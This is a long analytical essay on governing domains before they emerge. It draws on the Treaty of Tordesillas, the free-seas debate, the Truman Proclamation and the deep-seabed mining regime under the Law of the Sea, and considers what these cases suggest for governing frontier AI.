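# Governing oceans, industry and atomic energy before they emerged, and what carries over to AI

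## What does it mean to govern a domain before it exists?

States have several times written rules for a source of power before anyone could use it, or tried to capture it before their rivals did. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, came out of one such attempt. In December 1953, when no country yet ran a nuclear power station, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly a body that would share civilian nuclear technology and keep nuclear weapons from spreading. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the future of nuclear energy looked as uncertain to the founders of the nuclear order as the future of AI does to policymakers now. Several leading figures of the time believed that nobody could stop nuclear weapons from spreading.

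Anticipatory governance means making rules or institutions for a technology or domain before its main uses and effects exist. It matters most in a strategic domain, an area of activity whose control changes the relative power of states. Nuclear energy is a strategic domain and also a dual-use technology, meaning it has both civilian and military or harmful uses. This made the work of the founders of nuclear governance harder than it looks in retrospect. Röhrlich points out that most later crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were about where the line between peaceful and dangerous use ran. Governments had to negotiate that line because it could not be derived from the physics.

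### Access, promotion and denial

Governments acting before a domain emerged have done three different things: set rules for access to it, promoted their own capability in it, and denied a capability to others (sometimes also to themselves).

Access rules determine who may use a domain and who owns what comes out of it. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995) sorts these rules by who holds the rights. An international body can hold them, as with the deep seabed. Each coastal state can hold them in its own exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea whose resources belong to the nearest state. Or nobody holds them and everyone may enter, as on the high seas. According to the paper, scholars expect open access to be efficient but to leave unequal shares. They expect national zones to narrow the gaps between states, though not necessarily within them, and international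 ownership to spread gains more evenly but be much less efficient. States that argue over access rules for an empty domain are therefore already arguing over how to divide its gains, even if they don't yet know how large those gains will be.

Promotion does not require a treaty or a rival's consent. A government uses its own budget, tariffs or purchasing to build a capability before the market would. Often it does this to support an infant industry, a new industry that cannot yet compete with foreign producers but might after a period of protection.

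Denial and restraint usually work through something scarce. Input control means governing a technology through something it needs, such as uranium or advanced chips. For AI, the input usually proposed is compute, the processing power used to train or run a model, often measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual target is frontier AI, the most capable general AI models at a given time.

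Real policies mix these aims. Eisenhower offered to share civilian technology and restrain military technology in the same speech. On Röhrlich's reading, he was also trying to legitimise nuclear development despite its risks, draw public attention away from the military uses of atomic energy, and shape the emerging world order. The aims are still worth distinguishing because the policies that serve them fail in different ways. A promotion policy can work even if every other country ignores it. An access rule works only if the other users respect it, and a denial policy can fail when one capable state finds another supplier.

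### Two arguments about ignorance

The standard objection to governing early is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A society can still change a technology's course early on, but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Many effects appear only when people deploy a technology at scale and rearrange their lives and firms around it, and that same rearranging gives people a stake in keeping things as they are.

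*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, restates Collingridge's dilemma as a tension between knowing about a risk and being able to control it, then checks it against several decades of regulation in industrial democracies. The dilemma does not hold up in its absolute form. Regulators did well with new technologies whose risks were familiar. A novel factory, for example, still emits pollutants that chemists already understand. Regulators also did well with civil aviation and, despite its reputation, civil nuclear power, the technology that Collingridge thought showed his dilemma most strongly. Knowledge of the risks was poor there, but control was unusually good because engineers could build in layers of backup and a small number of competent organisations ran the reactors. The hard cases include newly discovered causes of harm, risks that depend on how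 people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". That last description fits a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, spreads through many industries and changes how they work.

The successes are weaker evidence about what would work between states. A national regulator that acts late can still enforce its rules through courts and police, but states that act late have only bargaining and pressure to use on one another.

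Collingridge proposed ways to act early despite his dilemma, largely by limiting the damage from mistakes. He wanted decisions to be corrigible, meaning that errors are easy to correct once found. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, watching for entrenchment, and preferring many small units to a few enormous ones. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more than they engage with these answers. They add that knowledge of similar past decisions may be enough to avoid the big mistakes, even when nobody has operating knowledge of a new technology.

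A second argument starts from the same ignorance but reaches a nearly opposite conclusion. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan argued in 1985 that people agree more readily on rules than on particular outcomes, because rules are general and long-lasting, which makes it hard for anyone to work out how a rule will affect them. This uncertainty about who will gain is known as the veil of uncertainty. In their example, a dairy farmer will fight a cut in the support price for milk because it plainly costs him money, but he might back a general rule ending political interference in all prices, because its net effect on him is much harder to calculate.

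Young, in *Political leadership and regime formation* (1991), applied the idea to international bargaining. In his version, states know who they are but struggle to predict how a given arrangement will affect their interests over time. A country with a long coast and a small navy, for example, may not know whether in thirty years it will care more about fish, oil or free passage for its merchant ships. Young distinguishes this from the better-known veil of ignorance of the philosopher John Rawls, behind which people do not know their own place in society. The forum post *Are we in an Original Position regarding the interests of our descendants?* describes a later, related proposal by two RAND researchers, Douglas Ligor and Luke Matthews, to use Rawls's veil to think about the rules for outer space.

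Collingridge's argument and the veil argument can both be true. If so, states would find it easiest to agree when they are least able to write a good rule. They could agree early and correct the rule later, but by then everyone would know who stands to lose from the correction. The procedure for revising a rule is therefore probably the part most worth settling before states know how the rule will affect them.

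The veil also has weaknesses. It can lift during the talks, since Levy and colleagues note that states often take two decades or more to agree on the terms of a regime (the agreed principles, rules and procedures in one area of international life), citing Antarctica and the northern fur seal. Uncertainty can also block agreement. Brennan and Buchanan expected cautious people to reject any rule with even a small chance of ruining them, and a state deciding whether to renounce a possible decisive weapon is in a similar position. Some states are also less ignorant than others, since a state with a technical lead usually has a fair idea of which rules would preserve that lead.

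### Four tests

To compare a sea, a cotton mill and a reactor one needs questions that make sense for all of them. Four will do:

1. Forecast: did the domain develop roughly as the rule-makers expected?
2. Timing: did they act before interests hardened?
3. Binding: did the rule hold the states that mattered, once the domain paid?
4. Revision: could the parties change the rule when they knew more?

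A case can pass one of these tests and fail another. The negotiators of the seabed mining regime acted long before there was an industry to oppose them, but they relied on a mistaken forecast that mining was imminent. The Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal to place dangerous atomic activities under an international body, was based on a sound expectation of an arms race, but it bound nobody because the powers never agreed to it.

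Binding is the easiest to misjudge from documents. Levy and colleagues call arrangements "dead letter regimes" when they have explicit written rules but little shared expectation that anyone will follow them. By their criteria, a rule is working when clear violations are rare, injured parties appeal to the rule in protest, and violators do not deny that it exists. They also describe Harald Müller's study of how a treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles operated inside governments that found it inconvenient. Influential agencies in Washington wanted a strategic defence programme that would have breached the treaty, and their counterparts in Moscow wanted a radar station at Krasnoyarsk that did breach it. In both capitals, the treaty became a critical resource for officials who opposed those policies. This effect is real, though weaker than enforcement, and counting inspectors or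 sanctions would not reveal it.

Later revision can correct rules based on a bad forecast. Levy and colleagues judged the first international responses to ozone loss and to pollution in the Mediterranean and the Baltic grossly inadequate. In each case, the states involved tightened the rules as knowledge improved, through institutions that the weak first agreement had created. Those problems already existed when the talks began, so the parties had something to measure. A domain with no activity offers much less to learn from, but it is also the kind most likely to change. Levy and colleagues found that a static arrangement could manage a static conflict, as the rules for divided Berlin did, but they expected such arrangements to be brittle when outside conditions changed.

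### What a few cases can support

The evidence for any general claim here is thin because there are few cases to study. In 1995, Levy and colleagues observed that most research on regimes examined a single case or compared a few. They also doubted that searching for necessary conditions would be productive, since different routes can lead to the same result.

The choice of precedents is biased because people remember cases for how they ended. The IAEA comes up in debates about AI because it exists and still works, while agencies that governments discussed but never founded leave little to cite. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA to the US Senate in May 2023. Researchers can partly guard against this bias by deciding what conditions would make a precedent apply before they choose one. Vermeer (2024) does roughly this in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, where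 he considers a nuclear-style international structure suitable for AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that can be monitored and controlled.

Nobody can rerun a case without the rule to see what difference the rule made. Talks on a regime for the Arctic archipelago of Svalbard stopped when war broke out in 1914, and the settlement of 1920 differed radically from the proposals of six years earlier. A historian who wants to credit the outcome to good institutional design has to rule out the war as the explanation.

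Some researchers have tried to use history more deliberately. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a seven-hour workshop that the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, and the Long Run Institute held in Washington in June 2024. The participants used backcasting, which means starting from a future they would like and working backwards to the steps that could lead there. Twelve people, among them business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, split into two groups. Each group received a scenario of human flourishing with AI in 2045 and had to explain how the world had got there. Over lunch they heard three historical cases, on machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth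 centuries, and then they tried the exercise again.

The morning groups had mostly criticized details of the scenarios. In the afternoon, one group discussed whether twentieth-century institutions could survive the change, and the other discussed regulation and investment. Lempert and colleagues think the history helped cause this shift, though they say they made no formal evaluation. Their explanation is also uncertain because participants had received a thirty-page version of the cases before the day began, and because a second conversation among the same people may well range more widely than the first, whatever they hear over lunch. The proposal to run several workshops, give the history to only some of them, and compare the results is the right remedy. Participants also disagreed about the history itself, with some saying that regulation had killed innovation in the railroads and others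 blaming unions.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, largely rejects the idea of governing a domain before it exists. In March 2025 it criticized a draft report on frontier AI that California's governor had commissioned after vetoing a bill to regulate such models. The draft's case for anticipatory governance relied on a supposed missed opportunity to secure the internet in the 1970s, which the Project calls anachronistic reasoning. In 1975 there was no Internet Protocol, the Bell telephone monopoly was intact, and nobody intended the research network of the day to become a public medium. The Project argues that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and that path dependence would have locked in their guesses. It holds that people can anticipate problems "three or four years at most" ahead and should deal with them as they arise.

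This is a persuasive argument against writing detailed technical rules decades ahead. But the figure of three or four years is only an assertion, and some kinds of anticipation don't need a forecast. Genus and Stirling describe anticipation in responsible innovation as exploring possibilities rather than making predictions. The Project's other argument is harder to answer. It says that if governments had taken charge of networking early, telephone companies would have protected their revenues, and authoritarian states would have used the International Telecommunication Union, the UN body for telecommunications, to keep out unwanted information. If so, the veil of uncertainty was already thin in 1975, because anyone with an existing business or regime to defend could tell which rules would suit them.

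Path dependence also weakens the Project's conclusion. The Project praises the early choice of open architecture and free competition, but people made that choice without knowing what would follow, and it shaped the internet for decades. Waiting would not have let anyone avoid such a choice. And learning from problems as they arise works only when the first serious failure leaves room for correction. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attaches this condition to the cases it records of late but successful regulation.

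## How did states make law for seas they could not yet control?

### The Treaty of Tordesillas

In 1494 Spain and Portugal divided an ocean that neither had fully explored. On 7 June, fifteen months after Columbus returned from his first crossing, their envoys agreed at Tordesillas, in Castile, on a line from pole to pole, 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands. Portugal would own the land it found east of the line, and Castile the land it found to the west. Each crown also promised not to send ships to explore or trade on the other's side. According to *The Treaty of Tordesillas, June 7, 1494*, an entry in EHNE, a French online encyclopedia of European history, this gave each a monopoly over discovery, navigation and trade in its own half.

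A year earlier Pope Alexander VI had granted Castile everything beyond a line only 100 leagues out. King John II of Portugal thought that too close and negotiated with Castile directly. The extra 270 leagues protected the Portuguese route around Africa to India and gave Portugal the coast of Brazil, which it officially discovered only in 1500. EHNE mentions signs, but no formal evidence, that the Portuguese already knew of land there. If they did, only Castile was negotiating behind a veil of uncertainty.

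Teaching Legal History's *Treaty of Tordesillas* gives the treaty's clauses in English, and they show how much the negotiators had to leave open. They did not know where their line ran, because navigators could not yet measure longitude accurately at sea. They promised a joint survey within ten months, with equal numbers of pilots, astrologers and sailors from each side and some of each party aboard the other's ships. The survey never took place, and the two countries later argued about which island to measure from and how many leagues made a degree. The negotiators also did not know what Columbus, by then on his second voyage, might have found that month, so they agreed that anything Castilian ships discovered by 20 June would go to Portugal if it lay within the first 250 leagues and to Castile if it lay in the remaining 120.

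They overlooked the simpler problem that one meridian does not divide a globe. In the early 1510s the Portuguese reached the Moluccas, a group of clove-producing islands in what is now Indonesia. Spain replied that the treaty implied a second line on the far side of the world and that the islands fell in the Spanish half. Nobody could work out where that second line was. After years of skirmishes, the two crowns signed another treaty at Saragossa in 1529, which put the line 297.5 leagues east of the Moluccas. They were able to revise their bargain and kept it fairly well between themselves, although Spain later settled the Philippines, which lay on Portugal's side.

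France, England and later the Dutch Republic never accepted the division. They held that the pope's grants did not bind them and that a treaty binds only its signatories. Francis I of France supposedly asked to see the clause in Adam's will that shut him out of the world. *Diplomacy and the Papal Donation 1493-1585* (Hoffman, 1973) traces his remarks to a cardinal's letter of 1541 that passed on reports from the French court, so the wording is doubtful. His actions are better documented. He paid for Giovanni da Verrazzano's Atlantic voyages in the 1520s, and the French later founded colonies in Portuguese Brazil and Spanish Florida, according to the BnF, the French national library. The BnF also records that in 1532 Pope Clement VII limited the division to lands already discovered. Spain negotiated separate articles about the Indies with France in 1544 and again in 1556, which suggests that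 Tordesillas had not settled the matter. From the 1640s Spain and Portugal conceded that foreigners could sail in these waters.

Spain and Portugal acted early with the Treaty of Tordesillas and could amend it, but they forecast poorly and failed to bind the states that later became major sea powers. Those states had gained nothing from the treaty's dividing line, and no fleet of the time could patrol half the world's oceans to enforce it. The treaty's lasting effect was on land, where Portugal kept Brazil.

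### Grotius and Selden

Portugal's claim to the eastern seas provoked the best-known argument for open seas. In February 1603 a Dutch captain seized the Portuguese ship *Santa Catarina* in the Straits of Singapore. Its cargo sold in Amsterdam for more than three million guilders, slightly less than the English government's yearly revenue. The Dutch East India Company asked Hugo Grotius, a twenty-one-year-old lawyer, to write a legal defence of the capture. In 1609, again at the company's urging, he published one chapter of it as *Mare Liberum* ("The Free Sea"), while the Dutch were negotiating a truce with Spain in which access to Asian trade was at stake. The historian David Armitage tells this story in his introduction to a 2004 edition of *The Free Sea*. The published chapter does not mention the *Santa Catarina* and makes a general argument about the rights of all nations.

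Grotius argued that God gave the world to everyone in common, and that people come to own part of it only by taking physical hold of it and using it. He thought people could own land because they can enclose it and change it by their labour, but that nobody could own the sea, because it is fluid and always changing and its fish seemed inexhaustible. Portugal could still have had jurisdiction over the route to Asia without owning the water. Grotius answered that the rights to sail and to trade come from natural law, which neither custom nor the pope can alter. He took much of this from Spanish jurists so that he could use Spain's own legal tradition against the Portuguese, whom the Spanish king then ruled.

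John Selden, an English lawyer, replied in *Mare Clausum* ("The Closed Sea") that people could occupy the sea and that rulers had done so since antiquity. He wrote that the kings of England had since time immemorial held the waters around Britain as far as the coasts of Spain, France, the Low Countries, Germany and Denmark, and that nobody could fish, sail or fight there without their permission. Grotius had argued mainly from the physical nature of the sea, but Selden filled his book with records of what governments had claimed.

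Selden's book arose from a dispute over herring. *Debating the Free Sea in London, Paris, The Hague and Venice* (van Ittersum, 2021) explains that James I and Charles I both tried to tax the Dutch fleets that fished off Scotland and England. Selden gave James a fair copy in 1619, but the king worried about offending his brother-in-law, the king of Denmark, and asked for cuts. The book was not published until December 1635, a few months after Charles had sent out fleets with orders to make other nations recognise English sovereignty of the seas. Selden had his own reasons to cooperate, since the crown had imprisoned him for his part in the parliamentary opposition and had lifted the last conditions of his bail only that January.

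Many people expected Grotius to answer, but by then he was Sweden's ambassador in Paris, and Sweden claimed exclusive rights in the Baltic. He also blamed the Dutch authorities for his imprisonment and exile, and declined to help them. They instead commissioned his relative Dirk Graswinckel, who had recently published a defence of Venice, which claimed the Adriatic. Graswinckel tried to uphold both Dutch freedom at sea and Venetian ownership of the Adriatic, and van Ittersum judges that he arguably failed. His reply was never printed.

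Both books have a mixed record as rules made in advance. Grotius was right that no state would succeed in closing the oceans to shipping, but he was wrong about the fish. His natural law had no procedure for amendment, so states later changed it by claiming exceptions. Selden's claim did not bind the Dutch, but he looks less mistaken now than he would have in 1900, because coastal states have since taken control of the fish and minerals in much of the sea.

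### The cannon-shot rule

The two camps were closer on coastal waters than the titles of their books suggest. William Welwod, a Scottish jurist who attacked Grotius in 1613 over fishing, agreed with him that the high seas should stay free. The practical question was how far from land a state's authority extended.

The counts of medieval Flanders claimed the water from Dunkirk to Cadzand, as far out as a sailor could still see the coast (Sicking, 2024, *Mare liberum, mare clausum en de territoriale wateren*). When robbers took goods from ships there, merchants of the Hanseatic League, an association of northern trading towns, went to the count for justice. The kings of France and England recognised his claim. By claiming only a few miles, the counts implied that the water beyond was free. Grotius based his two limits on the free sea, visibility from the coast and command from the land, on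 such local customs. On Sicking's reading, the free sea was an old idea from Roman law, and the closed ocean was a new one that arose when Spain and Portugal divided the ocean between them.

In 1702 the Dutch jurist Cornelius van Bynkershoek argued for a general rule that a state's authority over the sea extends as far as its weapons can reach from the shore. This cannon-shot rule gave a state jurisdiction over the water where it could enforce its orders, and other governments could accept it without accepting any claims about medieval history. Denmark-Norway's claim to the northern seas, by contrast, rested at first on the belief that land joined Norway to Greenland, which would have made the sea between them a large bay. When this proved false, the crown kept the claim and argued instead that it owned both shores, although it had lost contact with Greenland in the fifteenth century.

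Bynkershoek's rule depended on the range of guns, which were improving, so governments replaced it with a fixed distance. In 1793 Thomas Jefferson, then US secretary of state, provisionally adopted one sea league, or three nautical miles, and this became the most common limit. It did not increase when artillery soon began to fire much further.

### Did free seas depend on the strongest navies?

Trade seems to predict a state's position on free navigation better than naval strength does. The Dutch needed to pass through waters that other states claimed, and later so did Britain. The history only partly supports the common explanation that free navigation lasted because it suited the leading naval powers. Britain let its old claims to the surrounding seas lapse as its navy and merchant fleet came to dominate the world's, and it defended open navigation in the nineteenth century. But Spain and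 Portugal, the leading ocean powers of the sixteenth century, wanted closed seas. Charles I asserted his closed sea just as he was sending out new fleets, and his secretary of state, Sir John Coke, wrote that by commanding the seas a king could keep his neighbours on their guard whenever he liked.

Free navigation may also have lasted partly because closing the sea was not worth the money to any state, even the one with the largest fleet. Dunley (2026) points out in *A Sea Control Revolution?* that in classical naval strategy, even the strongest state expected to control only limited areas for limited periods. To close an ocean, a state would have had to patrol it constantly to keep out ships that were mostly passing through, and the water had no value except as a route. If this explanation is right, free navigation should have weakened once the sea contained something worth guarding. That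 is roughly what happened after 1945, starting with the state that had the strongest navy in the world.

### The Truman Proclamation

On 28 September 1945 US President Harry Truman claimed the mineral resources of the continental shelf, the shallow underwater margin of the continent. The claim appears in *President Truman's Proclamations on U. S. Policy Concerning Natural Resources* (Truman, 1945) and rested on a forecast by American experts, who believed that oil and other minerals lay under many parts of the shelf and that using them was "already practicable" or soon would be. They were right, though most of the shelf was still out of reach. The first productive well out of sight of land came two years later, off Louisiana, in about 20 feet of water.

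Truman gave several reasons why these resources should belong to the nearest state. Anyone working them would need cooperation and protection from the shore. The shelf was an extension of the land, and an oil pool might begin under the land and continue out to sea. A country also had to watch activities off its coast for its own security. He left the waters above the shelf as high seas, open to free navigation, and proposed to settle boundaries with neighbouring states on "equitable principles". The proclamation set no outer limit, but an accompanying press release described the shelf as generally ending at a depth of 100 fathoms, about 180 metres.

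A second proclamation the same day dealt with fish. Truman said new methods had intensified fishing over wide areas and threatened some stocks with depletion, a possibility Grotius had ruled out. The United States would set up conservation zones in the high seas off its coasts, regulating them alone where only Americans fished and by agreement where other nations fished too. Truman conceded the same right to any other state that respected American fishing interests.

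In *Truman proclamations*, Dunlap (2021) calls the American proclamations the first unilateral claims of their kind by a coastal state. Argentina arguably claimed the seabed first, since a list of national claims by the American Branch of the International Law Association (1950) includes an Argentine decree of January 1944. But the American claim set off a rush of others. Mexico issued its own proclamation a month later, Argentina issued a further decree in October 1946, and Chile and Peru followed in mid-1947.

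Chile and Peru claimed the water as well as the seabed, out to 200 nautical miles. Their coasts drop steeply into deep water, so a right to the shelf alone would have been worth little, but the sea above was rich in fish. Truman had tried to secure the oil under the seabed while keeping the sea above it open to his navy. Other governments could apply his reasoning about nearness, conservation and security to whatever resources lay off their own coasts. Truman's policy also hurt American relations with Latin America, according to Tran (2021).

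### A limit that moves with technology

In 1958 a conference in Geneva adopted a treaty on the continental shelf. Under its first article, a coastal state had rights over the adjacent seabed out to where the water was 200 metres deep and, beyond that, to wherever the water was shallow enough for people to exploit the resources below. Lawyers call the second part the exploitability clause.

The treaty set the outer limit of the shelf at a depth of 200 metres or the greatest depth at which anyone could exploit the seabed, whichever was deeper. In 1958 no one could exploit the seabed as deep as 200 metres, so the exploitability clause had no effect. Once drillers passed that depth, every improvement that let them work deeper would move the legal boundary further out to sea, without any government having to negotiate or announce anything. The only other restriction was that the seabed be "adjacent"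 to the coast, and the treaty did not define that word. The boundary could therefore keep moving until it reached the deep ocean floor, when coastal states could divide almost the whole seabed among themselves.

The clause was also unclear about whose technology counted. If each state's own technology counted, a rich country would have a wider shelf than a poor one with an identical coast. If the world's best technology counted, one company's success off Texas would enlarge every coastal state's shelf at once. Governments could also disagree about whether a test well was enough or whether production had to be profitable.

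Cannon range had the same defect, but governments had fixed it by choosing a set distance before guns improved much. They had less incentive to do this for the seabed, because every coastal state would gain as the limit moved outward. Landlocked states would lose, as would anyone who wanted the world to hold the deep seabed in common. Negotiators later took up that aim in Part XI of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

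The 1982 Convention set fixed distances in place of a limit that moved as drilling improved. It gave each coastal state an exclusive economic zone of up to 200 nautical miles, with rights over the fish, the seabed and other economic uses, while other states kept the freedom to sail and fly through it. Where the continental margin extends further, a state can claim the seabed beyond 200 miles, but only as far as 350 miles from the coast or 100 miles past the line where the water is 2,500 metres deep. Chile and Peru had chosen the same 200-mile width in 1947. Everyone can measure that distance, though nothing in geology or biology requires it.

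The claims that began in 1945 do much better on the four tests than Tordesillas. Truman's forecast was sound, and he acted before other countries had oil rigs to defend. Other coastal states honoured the principle largely because each could make the same claim, whereas France and England had gained nothing from the Tordesillas line. States also revised the rule, although they took twenty-four years to close the gap they had left in 1958. Overall, the revisions extended control farther from the coast.

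States may still be extending their control over the sea. Dunley calculates that exclusive economic zones now cover roughly 40 per cent of the world's seas, and argues that governments increasingly treat their economic rights there as sovereignty. China and other claimants in the South China Sea assert a power to exclude foreign ships that the Convention does not give them. Even in Australia, which objects to such claims, a senator described Chinese warships in the country's economic zone as sailing into "another sovereign country". Such claims are straining the navigation rights that Truman reserved in 1945 and the naval powers kept in 1982.

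## What happened to the deep-sea mining rules written before there was an industry?

The national claims that followed the Truman Proclamation covered the continental margin. The deep ocean floor lies beyond it, mostly four to six kilometres down. Potato-sized nodules containing manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt lie on parts of the floor, and they take millions of years to grow. The *Challenger* expedition found them in the 1870s, but only a few oceanographers knew about them until the late 1950s. Governments had written a detailed legal code for mining them by 1982, but as of November 2026 nobody has mined them commercially.

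### Mero, Pardo and an imagined industry

John Mero, an American mining engineer, made the case for mining the nodules in *The Mineral Resources of the Sea* (1965). He estimated from sparse samples and photographs that the Pacific floor held more than one and a half trillion tonnes of them. He thought some of their metals were building up faster than the world consumed them, and he calculated that companies could raise and refine the nodules at a profit.

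On 1 November 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, took Mero's figures to the General Assembly. He told delegates that, at 1960 rates of consumption, the Pacific nodules held enough copper for 6,000 years and enough nickel for 150,000, compared with 40 and 100 years for the known reserves on land. He feared that the few countries with the technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves and put weapons on it. He wanted a new international agency to hold the ocean floor for everyone and spend the proceeds mainly on poor countries. He expected the agency to take in around $6 billion a year by 1975, from oil as well as minerals, if states set it up by 1970 and stopped their own claims at a depth of about 200 metres or twelve miles from shore.

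There was good evidence at the time that deep-sea mining would not soon be profitable. The historian Sam Robinson argues in *Scientific imaginaries and science diplomacy* that diplomats in these years responded to capabilities that people anticipated but nobody had. In 1966 U.S. Steel ran some nodules through its plant and found that extracting the metals cost far more than they would sell for. Two years later the chief of mineral economics at the US Department of the Interior warned that the nodules had a long way to go from scientific curiosity to world resource. In 1969 a federal commission on marine science concluded that, even on the most favourable technical assumptions, the return on capital would be marginal at best. Many senior American officials knew how large the gap was between what people anticipated and what the industry could do.

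The forecast survived partly because so many groups had a use for it. Mining companies and defence contractors wanted new business. The US Navy publicised its plans for underwater bases to protect its budget while attention was on the space programme. American steelmakers depended on imported manganese. The forecast threatened poor countries, which had no means of checking it. According to Robinson, in 1967 the ten most industrialised countries spent $570 million on marine research and ran 453 research vessels, while Latin America, Africa and Asia (without South Africa and Japan) together spent less than $7.5 million and ran 47. Some of what poor countries could see was also misleading. The *Glomar Explorer*, which its owners presented as a nodule-mining ship, turned out in 1975 to have been a CIA vessel built to lift a sunken Soviet submarine.

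Robinson considers it pointless to grade old predictions for accuracy and instead studies how belief in them affected politics. That is a reasonable way to study the 1960s, but the accuracy of this forecast also matters because negotiators later based production formulas and royalty rates on it.

### The 1971 ban on seabed nuclear weapons

Pardo had raised two dangers, and governments dealt with the military one quickly. The Seabed Treaty opened for signature in February 1971, little more than three years after his speech. Its parties promised not to place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on the ocean floor beyond a twelve-mile coastal zone.

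The two superpowers gave up very little. Both knew from experience how hard it was to operate in the deep sea, and one ocean scientist of the time thought that underwater weapon installations would cost far more than the space programme. Submarines already carried nuclear missiles and, unlike fixed installations, could move. The Soviet Union at first tried to ban conventional weapons and surveillance equipment too, which would have covered the listening devices that the US Navy had laid on the seabed to track submarines. The final treaty did not cover them. Robinson observes that the negotiators removed the nuclear question and conveniently avoided the wider question of demilitarisation.

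Washington and Moscow could each work out that they would give up almost nothing under the ban and would avoid an expensive race, so the veil of uncertainty doesn't explain this agreement. Agreement was also easier because a prohibition leaves no proceeds to divide and only two countries had to be persuaded.

Deep-sea mining had none of these advantages. Canada exported nickel, Chile and Zambia exported copper, and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) exported cobalt. Their governments could tell at once that cheap metal from the sea would hurt them. The countries with mining companies wanted secure access, and most of the rest wanted a share. So governments had a good idea from the start of what they stood to gain or lose, although everybody was badly wrong about when mining would begin.

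### How Part XI was supposed to work

Most states agreed early on that the deep seabed should be the common heritage of mankind, a legal principle under which no state may own a resource and its benefits are to be shared. In May 1970 President Nixon proposed that states give up their claims to seabed resources below a depth of 200 metres and treat them as common heritage. That December the UN General Assembly declared that the principle applied to the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions, including the Soviet bloc's. A conference that ran from 1973 to 1982 turned the principle into rules, which became Part XI of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

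Part XI calls this seabed "the Area". No state may claim any of it, or acquire its minerals except under the Convention, and other states must not recognise such a claim. All rights to the minerals belong to mankind as a whole, and an International Seabed Authority, based in Kingston, Jamaica, acts on mankind's behalf. Every member has a vote in the Authority's Assembly. Most of the working decisions are made by a Council of 36, with seats reserved for large consumers of the metals, investors, exporters and developing countries.

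The hardest question was who would do the mining. Developing countries wanted the Authority to do it all, while industrial countries wanted it only to license companies. In 1976 Henry Kissinger, then US secretary of state, backed a compromise known as the parallel system, in which companies with a sponsoring state would mine alongside the Authority's mining arm, the Enterprise. Member states would finance the Enterprise's first mine, half through interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

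The Enterprise also needed somewhere to mine, and it had no survey ships. To solve this, the site-banking rule required each applicant to propose an area big enough for two mines, divide it into two parts of equal estimated commercial value, and hand over its survey data for both. The Authority then had 45 days to choose one part to reserve for the Enterprise or for developing countries, and the applicant got the other.

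The rule worked like letting one child cut the cake and the other choose. Suppose a company has found nodules that it thinks are worth $200 million. If it divides them into parts worth $120 million and $80 million, the Authority will take the better part and leave the company with $80 million. If it divides them evenly, it gets $100 million whichever part the Authority takes. An even division is therefore the company's safest choice, provided that the Authority can tell a good site from a bad one. If the Authority chose blindly, the company would expect $100 million on average from either division, and if the company could make the poorer part look richer on paper, it would keep the $120 million part. This is why the company's duty to hand over its data mattered so much. Even with honest data, the rule acted as a tax on exploration, since the company paid to survey two sites and received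 one.

The land-based producers got a production ceiling, which would apply for about 25 years. Negotiators tied it to nickel, expected to be one of the main earners among the nodule metals. If *N* is the trend in world nickel consumption, *p* the year before commercial mining begins, and *s* the year five years before *p*, then the most nickel that the whole Area could produce in year *t* was:

*N(p) − N(s) + 0.6 × [N(t) − N(p)]*

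Miners could supply five years' worth of past growth in demand plus 60 per cent of all growth after that. If consumption is 100 units in year *s* and grows at 3 per cent a year, it reaches about 116 in year *p* and 156 ten years later. The ceiling is then 16 units plus 60 per cent of 40, or about 40 units, a quarter of the world market. This was a loose limit for an industry with no output. Companies disliked it mainly because the Authority had to authorise production within it, so a firm could spend heavily on exploration and then be refused authorisation because the ceiling had been reached.

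Compulsory technology transfer caused more anger. If the Enterprise could not buy suitable mining equipment and know-how on the open market, a contractor had to supply its own on "fair and reasonable" commercial terms. Contractors owed the same duty to developing countries working a reserved site. A contractor that used another firm's technology had to get that firm's written assurance that it would supply it on the same terms.

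The last mechanism was a review conference, to be held fifteen years after commercial production began, to examine how the system had worked and correct any mistakes. If its members could not agree within five years, three-quarters of the states could adopt amendments, which would bind every party once three-quarters had ratified them. The drafters made no provision for mining failing to start. Commercial production has still not begun, so under the original terms the fifteen years would not have started either.

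### A computer model in the negotiations

The delegates had to decide how much a miner should pay, but no mine existed whose accounts they could examine. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led by J. Daniel Nyhart had published a computer model of a hypothetical nodule mine in 1978. The model calculated the investor's rate of return from the costs, metal prices and fees that a user entered.

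*Getting to Yes* (1981), by Roger Fisher and William Ury, describes how the model changed the talks. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, and the United States wanted none. The Indian delegate saw from the model how his fee would affect a company that had to pay it five years before it sold any metal. An investor who needs a 15 per cent annual return must get back about $121 million in year five to justify paying $60 million at the start. The delegate agreed to reconsider. The Americans, who had relied mostly on what mining companies told them, learned from the same model that a mine could afford some initial fee, and they changed their position too.

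James Sebenius, who served on the American delegation, also argues in *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) that parties who disagree about the future can sometimes use the disagreement to reach a deal. Developing countries expected seabed mines to be very profitable, while companies said they would barely be profitable, so both could accept charges that rose with profits. Under the Convention, a contractor could choose to pay 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent afterwards, or a smaller charge plus a share of the profits attributable to mining. That share rose from 35 to as much as 70 per cent as the contractor's rate of return increased.

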